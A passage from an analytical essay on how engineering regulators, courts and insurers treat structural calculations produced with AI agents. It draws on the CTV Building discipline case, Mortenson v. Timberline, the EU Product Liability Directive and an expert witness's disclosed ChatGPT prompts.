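| Competence | Understand what AI can and can't do | Already be competent in the work itself | Understand AI's risks and limits, or don't use it | Know the tool well enough to judge its results |
| Validation | Independent checks | Verify the inputs and be able to reproduce the output without AI | Confirm results as for any software | Test the tool on problems with known answers and verify its output independently |
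| Records | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Inputs, outputs, methods and checks | Nothing specific to AI | Tool, version, role and checks |
| Telling clients | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Advise them about emerging technologies | Required if AI materially influences the work |
| Force | Advice | Guidelines on a binding rule | Advice, alongside binding duties | Guideline that can lead to discipline |

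The last row needs careful reading. In North Carolina, an engineer who seals work without having been in responsible charge of it breaks a binding rule, whatever the status of the guidelines. In Alberta, the notice is general advice, but engineers must still follow the regulator's standard for validating and authenticating their work. Newfoundland's regulator warns that engineers who ignore its guideline could face discipline.

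Newfoundland's guideline is the most detailed. It sensibly requires testing a tool on known problems, but does not say how many. If a tool is wrong one time in ten and errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five of five problems right is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. An engineer would need 29 problems to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5 percent. The guideline is also inconsistent about disclosure. One passage calls for references to the tools, data and checks in every professional document that involved AI, and another requires disclosure only where AI materially influences the work.

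In November 2026, CIBSE, Britain's professional body for building services engineers, published a position statement on the opportunities, risks and safeguards of AI in building engineering (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*). The statement was the first task of a working group of engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and representatives of AI start-ups, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*. The statement is guidance, and most British engineers don't need a licence to practise, so a regulator could not withdraw one if they ignored it.

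British surveyors, by contrast, have a binding standard. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), took effect on 9 March 2026 and covers RICS members and regulated firms.

The guidance from NCEES, North Carolina, Alberta and Newfoundland gives no example of an engineer disciplined over work produced by AI. Alberta's regulator says it will handle complaints about AI like any others. In Newfoundland, the committee that considers complaints will look at how the engineer tested the tool, verified and supervised the work, and reported the use of AI. The opinion on Engineer A was an ethical judgment and imposed no penalty.

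### The CTV Building

A New Zealand disciplinary case shows what can happen when an engineer uses unfamiliar analysis software and nobody reviews the work. The six-storey CTV Building in Christchurch fell within 20 seconds of an earthquake on 22 February 2011, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Commission Faults Designer, Engineer for Christchurch Building's Collapse* (2012). The collapse killed 115 people. David Harding designed the building in 1986 while working for Alan Reay, the sole principal of a small firm.

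According to *Disciplinary Committee Decision* (McMenamin, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the design was difficult because most of the building's sideways strength came from walls outside its north face, so an earthquake would twist it. The code required a three-dimensional analysis for irregular buildings of more than four storeys. Harding used the ETABS program at the University of Canterbury. He had spent about five years working mainly on roads and other civil works for a district council and had never been responsible for an ETABS analysis. Engineering New Zealand's *Elms and Stannard v Harding Summary* says he had rejoined Reay's firm to gain experience of multi-storey buildings.

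Andrew Buchanan, an expert witness, told the committee that the outer edges of this building would move twice as far as its centre of mass. If the middle of a floor moved 20 millimetres, columns at the edge might have to move 40. The engineer could not apply the program's printout directly to the beams and columns, and had to work through them one at a time. John Henry, Harding's predecessor at the firm, had known the program's limitations and made extra calculations for the corners of a similar building. The Royal Commission that investigated the collapse concluded that Harding did not know those limitations.

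Harding told the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission that his first ETABS runs showed too much movement between floors. After four or five runs he suggested another structural wall, on the south side, and with it the results met the code. Reay remembered their conversation about the wall differently, and the Commission's *Canterbury Television Building (CTV)* does not settle exactly what they said.

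The Commission said that the fundamental mistakes did not depend on the ETABS analysis. They included poorly designed joints between beams and columns, and floors tied too weakly to the north walls. An expert user of the program could have made them too, so it would be wrong to blame the collapse on the software or on Harding's inexperience with it.

The Commission also criticised the supervision. The firm recorded about three hours of Reay's time on the design and about 277 hours for three draughtsmen. Harding believed that Reay was reviewing the design by looking over the draughtsmen's shoulders, and said he would have "bailed out right then" if he had known otherwise. Reay said that the firm had no review process and relied on the city council. The Commission held that Reay should not have relied on Harding's confidence and let him work unchecked. The other structural engineers who gave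 evidence all said that somebody else in their firms reviewed each design.

Reay denied the complaint. He pointed out that Harding was a registered engineer who had just worked on a twelve-storey building. He also pointed out that the Commission had found that Harding misrepresented his experience, and argued that checking another engineer's work would relieve that engineer of responsibility. The committee replied that the twelve-storey building was regular and that Henry had done its ETABS analysis. It considered Harding's title and salary irrelevant to whether he could design this building.

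In September 2024, nearly 12 years after the first complaint, the committee admonished Reay, fined him 750 New Zealand dollars and ordered him to pay 1,000 in costs. These were the maximum amounts. Reay had resigned from the engineers' institution in 2014, and the courts had to decide whether it could still discipline him. Harding's only penalty, in 2014, was publication of the decision against him. The committee did not rule on why the building collapsed.

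An office that trusts an AI agent with an irregular building because the agent did well on regular ones would repeat Reay's argument about the twelve-storey building. Under the Newfoundland guideline, engineers should check that a language model comes from a reputable provider, but a provider's reputation, like Harding's title, is little evidence of competence. The guideline also rightly recommends more human review of such tools.

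Reay also expected Harding to ask for help, but as Harding said, "you don't know what you don't know". An agent may likewise give no sign that anything is wrong. For example, the agents built by Jeon and colleagues gave no sign of a problem when they chose an unsuitable method for a bridge girder.

### Treating AI like any other software

Alberta's notice tells engineers to treat AI results no differently from results produced by software, calculators or lookup tables. The main advantage is that this leaves no doubt that the engineer is responsible. Newfoundland's guideline also holds the engineer responsible, and says engineers cannot use software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. Alberta's approach also avoids the need to define AI. Newfoundland's definition includes "predictive analytics", which could cover even a straight line fitted through test results.

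But these tools need very different checks. An engineer can check a value from a lookup table by looking it up again, and a beam program's bending moment with a one-line formula. Neither check would reveal that an AI agent had assumed a load nobody gave it. APEGA does require engineers to confirm that results are "appropriate" as well as accurate, which could cover such assumptions, but a busy engineer may not read that much into one word. The rule assigns responsibility correctly but gives engineers too little help with checking.

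### Involvement from the start

The best reason to require the engineer to be involved early is that some of the worst errors in past cases were in the initial assumptions, such as those about the bracing of the Hartford roof. An engineer who settles the assumptions before the agent starts has made those decisions personally. The engineer also has some idea of what the answer should look like, which may protect a little against automation bias.

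However, the rules already allow engineers to take charge of designs they did not start. ACEC's *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance* explains that in North Carolina, an engineer who changes the sealed documents of an unavailable colleague may assume responsible charge of the entire work. An engineer may also adapt a standard design to a new site after checking that it is adequate, suits the site and complies with the code. If a thorough review is enough in those cases, it is arguably enough for an agent's design too.

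One answer is that a successor takes over work that another engineer had to be in charge of, while an agent's design may never have had an engineer in charge. But early involvement guarantees little. Reay attended an early meeting with the builder and, by his own account, asked Harding about the layout because he worried about twisting. A better rule would require the engineer to approve the loads, supports and other main assumptions in writing before the agent uses them. A board could check that approval afterwards, but it can't tell from a drawing when the engineer became involved.

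### A reproducible record

North Carolina's guidelines expect engineers to be able to reproduce an AI system's output without any AI program. This is a strong test of competence, and it would have excluded the buyer of the CD-ROM. An engineer who meets it can still explain and defend the design if the AI company withdraws the model.

Taken literally, the requirement is impossible to meet, because no engineer solves hundreds of simultaneous equations by hand. It makes sense if the engineer may use conventional software, but rerunning the agent's saved script would reproduce the agent's mistakes. To test the agent's modelling, the engineer has to build a new model from the brief, and doing that for every design would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

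Rebuilding a sample is more practical. Suppose an office produces 40 models a week, 4 of them are wrong, and an engineer rebuilds 4 at random. The chance of picking at least one wrong model is about 36 percent in one week and 99 percent over ten weeks. The office would soon learn that its agent was unreliable, but by then it would have issued most of the wrong models, so sampling can't replace a check of each design.

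### Testing engineers on AI

A licensing board could require engineers to pass a test before they seal AI-made work. British surveying offers a loose precedent, since members who use AI in their services must have a basic understanding of it (Ward, 2026). A test would at least stop engineers from sealing the output of tools they know nothing about, and it would give boards a clear standard to enforce.

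The fundamental mistakes in the CTV Building were in ordinary structural engineering, which suggests that such a test could examine the wrong knowledge. Harding attended a three-day seminar on concrete design in July 1986, while he was preparing the plans. Reay cited this as evidence of competence, and the committee replied that training was not experience. An exam on how language models work would also soon be out of date. A test with planted errors, like the one suggested earlier for reviewers, would be more useful if it used a kind of structure the engineer normally designs.

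### Licensing firms or systems

Reay's firm had no review process, and licensing individual engineers does little to fix that. In Newfoundland, firms that practise engineering also need a permit. Under the new guideline, they should keep a list of approved AI tools and workflows, check the quality of the output and audit the systems regularly. In a response to the British government in August 2026, CIBSE (2026) made the general case for looking at organisations, arguing that competent people still produce poor results in firms with weak governance or too few resources. It added that voluntary schemes would not achieve enough coverage or consistency.

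A firm risks letting its policy replace an individual's judgment. Responsibility can also go unassigned, as in a project described by the State of Minnesota, where one engineer was responsible for the foundations and another for the precast concrete components, but nobody was in responsible charge of the whole structure. Those involved quickly corrected this after a review revealed it. A firm's permit should therefore add to the individual engineer's responsibility, not replace it.

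Licensing AI systems would let one body test each tool thoroughly, instead of leaving thousands of offices to test it badly. But an approval would cover only the version and the kinds of structure tested, and could give users too much confidence, as government approval of earthquake software did in Japan. Alberta already has a narrower rule, which requires licensed engineers who develop an AI product as part of their practice to validate and authenticate it. This makes a named person answerable for the tool, but it does not cover a general-purpose model whose makers are not licensed engineers.

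Any of these rules would also have gaps, because some engineering work needs no licence. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* reports that 53 American states and territories have exemptions, to varying degrees. An engineer who does exempt work with an AI agent may not have to seal the result.

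## Who is liable when a certified calculation is wrong

An engineer may have to pay for a wrong calculation whether or not it carries a seal. A licensing board can discipline the engineer, and a criminal court can impose a prison sentence, as one did in Panama, but neither necessarily compensates anyone. To recover money, a client or an injured person usually has to prove negligence or a breach of contract.

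### The steps of a negligence claim

In English and American law, a claimant must prove negligence on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. The engineer must have owed the claimant a duty of care, as engineers do to their clients and to people whom a collapse could injure. An engineer breaches that duty by working with less skill and care than the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the same position, and courts normally hear evidence from other engineers about what that standard involves. The claimant must also show that proper work would have prevented the loss (causation) and that the loss is of a kind the law compensates.

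Suppose an AI agent models a steel frame with 40 beams. The drawings call for steel that yields at 275 newtons per square millimetre, but the agent enters 355 for four of the beams. Those beams are 23 percent weaker than in the model, and the program passes them when it should fail them. Both grades of steel are equally stiff, so the forces and the sag in the model are still right, and comparing the total load with the support forces would not reveal the error. An inspector notices it a year later, before anyone is hurt, and strengthening the beams costs £200,000.

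If the engineer checked the model and kept a record, the record might show the approved loads, a hand calculation for the largest beam, and a comparison of ten randomly chosen beams with the drawings. A sample of ten misses all four wrong beams about 30 percent of the time. If other engineers testify that this was a normal amount of checking, the client will probably fail to prove a breach and will bear the cost.

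The client could answer that comparing all 40 grades would have taken a few minutes. The engineer would also struggle to call the error unforeseeable, because such agents got about one frame in ten wrong in published tests. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

An engineer who signed after a glance at the results, or who checked them properly but kept no record, may have no evidence except a memory of work done years earlier, though the client still has the burden of proof. If the court decides that there was no check, the client can easily prove a breach. Causation may be harder to prove. Judges ask whether a proper check would probably have found the error, though they seldom calculate the chance. A comparison of ten beams would have had a 70 percent chance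 of finding the error, so the client recovers the full £200,000, not 70 percent of it. If only one beam had been wrong, the chance would have been 25 percent, and the claim could fail even though the engineer had checked nothing.

A contract can also make a designer liable without negligence. The Danish contractor MT Højgaard followed a published international standard when it designed the foundations of the Robin Rigg wind farm, off the coast of Scotland. One figure in the standard was wrong by a factor of about ten, so the designers greatly overestimated the strength of the joints, which began to slip. The trial judge found that the contractor had not been negligent. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court nevertheless held it liable for repairs costing about €26 million, because a clause in the contract promised foundations that would last 20 years. An engineer who makes such a promise about an AI-made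 design takes on the risk of errors that no reasonable check would find.

### Mortenson v. Timberline

The engineer may then try to recover the money from the software company. The Washington Supreme Court's decision in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000) shows how difficult that can be. Mortenson, an American building contractor, had used Timberline's bidding software since at least 1990 and ordered eight copies of a newer version in July 1993. That December it used the program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. On the day of the bid, the program displayed "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the contract and then learned that its price was about $1.95 million lower than intended.

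A Timberline memo written nearly seven weeks before the order described a bug that appeared only when four conditions occurred together, and concluded that it did not seem to be a major problem. Other customers had apparently encountered the bug, and some received a newer version. Mortenson's lawyer, quoted in ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In*, said the program sometimes added incorrectly or failed to pick the lowest subcontractor bid.

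Timberline's licence limited its liability to the licence fee. Timberline had printed the terms on the disk packaging and in the manuals, but Mortenson said it had never seen them. The court held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the software, whether or not anyone had read them. It also held that a defect discovered later did not make such a limit unfair between two businesses. Justice Sanders disagreed and accused the majority of "blind deference to software manufacturers' preferred method of conducting business". Sanders argued that the signed purchase order was the contract and that the licence was only a proposal to change it.

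The court decided the case on the licence, so no trial established whether the bug caused the low bid or whether Mortenson was careless to ignore 19 error messages. The law firm Watt Tieder still lists the decision among the Washington cases that enforce such licence clauses.

### Why the vendor often escapes

Engineering software comes with similar terms. The manuals for SAP2000, the program the frame agents used, state that the engineer must verify the results independently and take responsibility for them. Suppose an office pays $500 a month for an AI agent, and the licence caps the developer's liability at a year's fees. If an error costs $2 million, the office can recover at most $6,000 from the developer, or 0.3 percent of the loss.

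Courts do not enforce every cap. In a British case, a program from the computer company ICL overstated the population of St Albans by nearly 3,000, so the council set its local tax too low. The licence capped ICL's liability at £100,000, although the company was insured for £50 million. In 1996 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the cap was unreasonable. British legislation lets judges reject unreasonable terms in a supplier's standard contract, so a British engineering firm has a better chance of overturning a cap than Mortenson had.

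A customer who sues for negligence instead of breach of contract faces another obstacle, because many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Mortenson's loss from its low bid was purely financial, and so is the cost of strengthening beams that haven't failed. Miller Nash's *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts* describes the state's old approach to construction disputes, which limited liability to the contract "if nothing broke and no one bled".

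The same court relaxed that approach in 2013, in a developer's case against an engineering firm, though by less than Miller Nash's headline suggests. According to Lane Powell's *Door opening to allow common negligence claims against construction professionals* (2013), clients can bring negligence claims in some circumstances unless the contract clearly rules them out. A client in Washington may therefore be able to sue an engineer for a financial loss that the engineer cannot recover from the software company.

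People injured in a collapse never agreed to the software licence, so the cap does not bind them. They could sue the developer for negligence. In the United States they could also argue that the software was a defective product, which can make its maker liable without proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product or a service. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) uses a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to explain why the classification matters. In an engineering case, the developer would probably blame the engineer who failed to check the output.

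### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on the maker's own computers. The maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older programs, although a substantial modification after that date can bring a program under the new rules.

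Under the new rules, a court can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume that the software was defective if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer can't limit this liability by contract, so a cap like Timberline's would have no effect. It also can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming somebody else's mistake, such as an engineer's poor check, although it may be able to recover part of the money from that person afterwards.

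The Directive protects individuals, not companies. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but it excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, as well as purely financial loss. If an AI-designed floor beam fell on a family, they could claim for their injuries and probably for damage to their house. A warehouse owner could not claim for damage to the warehouse, and Mortenson would have recovered nothing.

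Even an injured family might have to argue that a wrong calculation is a defect in the software. According to the Directive's preamble, information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A developer could therefore say that its agent only provided information, which an engineer chose to use. The family could reply that a tool sold for sizing beams is unsafe if it makes them too small. That argument seems stronger when the developer markets the tool for structural design than when an engineer has adapted a general chatbot. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so if an office builds its own agent from a free model, victims may have nobody to sue but the engineer.

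The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot invoke the Directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The Directive does not bind Britain, which has left the EU.

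### Could it be negligent not to use AI?

A person can also be negligent by failing to take a precaution. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs had received the weather forecast by radio and taken shelter. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

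In a later case, Hand expressed the reasoning as a formula. A person should take a precaution if

B < PL,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of a loss that it would prevent and L the size of that loss. Suppose 1.5 percent of an office's designs are still wrong after the ordinary check, and an AI check would find a third of these. If one wrong design in 100 leads to a loss of $2 million, the AI check is worth

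0.015 × 1/3 × 1/100 × 2,000,000 = $100

for each design. If it costs $75, mostly for the time engineers spend on false alarms, the office should use it. If the AI finds only a tenth of the wrong designs, the benefit drops to $30 and the office can reasonably do without it.

Nobody seems to have published these figures for structural design, so the argument is hard to use at present. Radios were cheap and delivered forecasts that sailors already trusted, whereas an AI checker might give an engineer false reassurance. The decision also formally concerned whether the tugs were fit to go to sea. Courts usually give more weight to the customs of a profession than to those of a trade, but in 1974 Washington's supreme court held eye doctors liable for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, even though the profession did not routinely test people of that age.

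*Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026), a study by the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, the ACEC Research Institute, advises firms to expect questions about why they did or did not use AI-assisted review. The institute interviewed 21 engineers, clients, lawyers, insurers and others, chosen for their experience, and does not present their views as representative of the profession. A claim against an engineer for not using AI as an extra check seems much more plausible than one for not letting it do the design, because an extra check leaves the engineer's own work in place.

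### The Watson Grinding expert

If a dispute reaches court, the court may see the instructions an engineer gave the AI. In 2020 leaking gas exploded at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, killing three people. Residents sued 3M, alleging that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an expert witness, Josh Autenrieth of KnightHawk Engineering, to write a report for its defence. The report cost $90,000, according to Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*.

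The plaintiffs' lawyers spotted a document that looked AI-made, requested Autenrieth's prompts, and received 350 pages of conversations with ChatGPT. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026, 404 Media) reports that he had asked for an "exceptional" report defending 3M's standard of care, and for one showing that the company was 0 percent at fault. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Irish Legal News says Autenrieth admitted in court that ChatGPT had produced most of the report, but stood by his credentials as an expert.

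Those credentials were in running industrial plants. BIC Magazine's *KnightHawk Engineering welcomes Josh Autenrieth* lists jobs in maintenance and reliability at Phillips 66, Dow Chemical and other companies, and does not mention an engineering licence. American courts generally don't require expert witnesses to have one, because they can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. His background was relevant to plant maintenance but gave the jury little reason to trust text he had not written.

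The jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and found 3M 30 percent responsible, according to the law firm Arnold & Itkin's press release *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). That share is about $18.5 million. The verdict does not show how much the prompts influenced the jury, and the report was not a certified design calculation. But an engineer who told an agent to adjust a model until every beam passed could face equally awkward questions.

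A federal judge in Connecticut has since ruled that an expert's prompts can be part of the basis for the expert's opinions, as Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains. The expert's team had used AI to select documents for her to read and had not kept a complete record of the prompts. The November 2026 ruling upheld an order that Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) calls apparently the first of its kind in a federal court. These rules cover people hired to testify, but in an American lawsuit over a design, the other side could generally request relevant prompts just as it could request emails and calculation sheets.

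Lacking a record can be just as damaging. Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony* describes a New York case in which an expert who had used Microsoft's Copilot could not remember the prompt or explain which sources the program relied on, and the court did not find the testimony credible. Most people interviewed for the ACEC study thought engineers should document their judgments, not every exchange with an AI system. That is good advice about what to write down, but an office that already has the full logs would be unwise to delete them.

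### Insurance

Engineers usually rely on professional liability insurance to pay these claims, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims involving any use of AI, intended for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which often exclude design errors anyway, so Berkley's exclusion would matter more to a certifying engineer. Other insurers have started to sell policies that specifically cover losses from faulty AI.

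Professional liability insurance normally covers claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the engineer did the work. Suppose an engineer signs an AI-made calculation in 2026, the insurer adds an exclusion in 2028, and the building cracks in 2029. The 2029 policy applies, and the engineer may have no cover for work that was insured when it was done.

Lawyers and insurers told the ACEC researchers that liability comes from a failure to take reasonable care, not from AI itself. That is a fair account of negligence law, but if an engineer's insurance policy has a broad AI exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay for their defence even when they reviewed the work carefully. The study sensibly recommends that firms reassess their cover as they use more AI. It also reports that some infrastructure owners now put terms about AI in their contracts, such as a duty to disclose its use.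 An engineer who ignores such a term could be liable for breach of contract even if the review met the standard of care.

### Should the signer bear the whole loss?

Making the signing engineer solely liable has practical advantages. The client knows whom to sue, and the engineer has a strong reason to check the output. The engineer also knows the building, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that somebody is using it to size beams. A developer facing unlimited liability might forbid all engineering uses, including those that would catch errors.

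But a developer may know about faults that no single user can see. Timberline had a memo about its bug before Mortenson ordered the program. 1,000 offices could each spend ten hours looking for such a fault when the developer could warn them all with one email, but a developer has less reason to send that email if it bears none of the loss.

Holding only the engineer liable can also leave victims short. Suppose a collapse causes $2 million of harm, and the engineer has only $1 million in insurance and assets. If only the engineer is liable, the victims recover $1 million. If a court holds the engineer 70 percent responsible and the developer 30 percent, and each pays only its own share, they recover $1.6 million. If either can be made to pay the whole amount, they recover all $2 million, and the developer covers what the engineer cannot pay. Texas generally requires defendants who are no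 more than 50 percent responsible to pay only their own share.

The fairest division is probably to keep the engineer fully liable to the client and to anyone injured, but let the engineer recover a share of the loss from the developer in some cases. These should include faults the developer knew about and did not disclose, and failures on a kind of structure for which it had advertised the tool. Liability caps in the software licence should not apply in either case. The engineer would still bear the loss if a proper check would have found a missing load, or if the tool was used on a structure its developer had excluded. To claim a share, the engineer would need to prove which version of the tool produced the calculation and what instructions it received.
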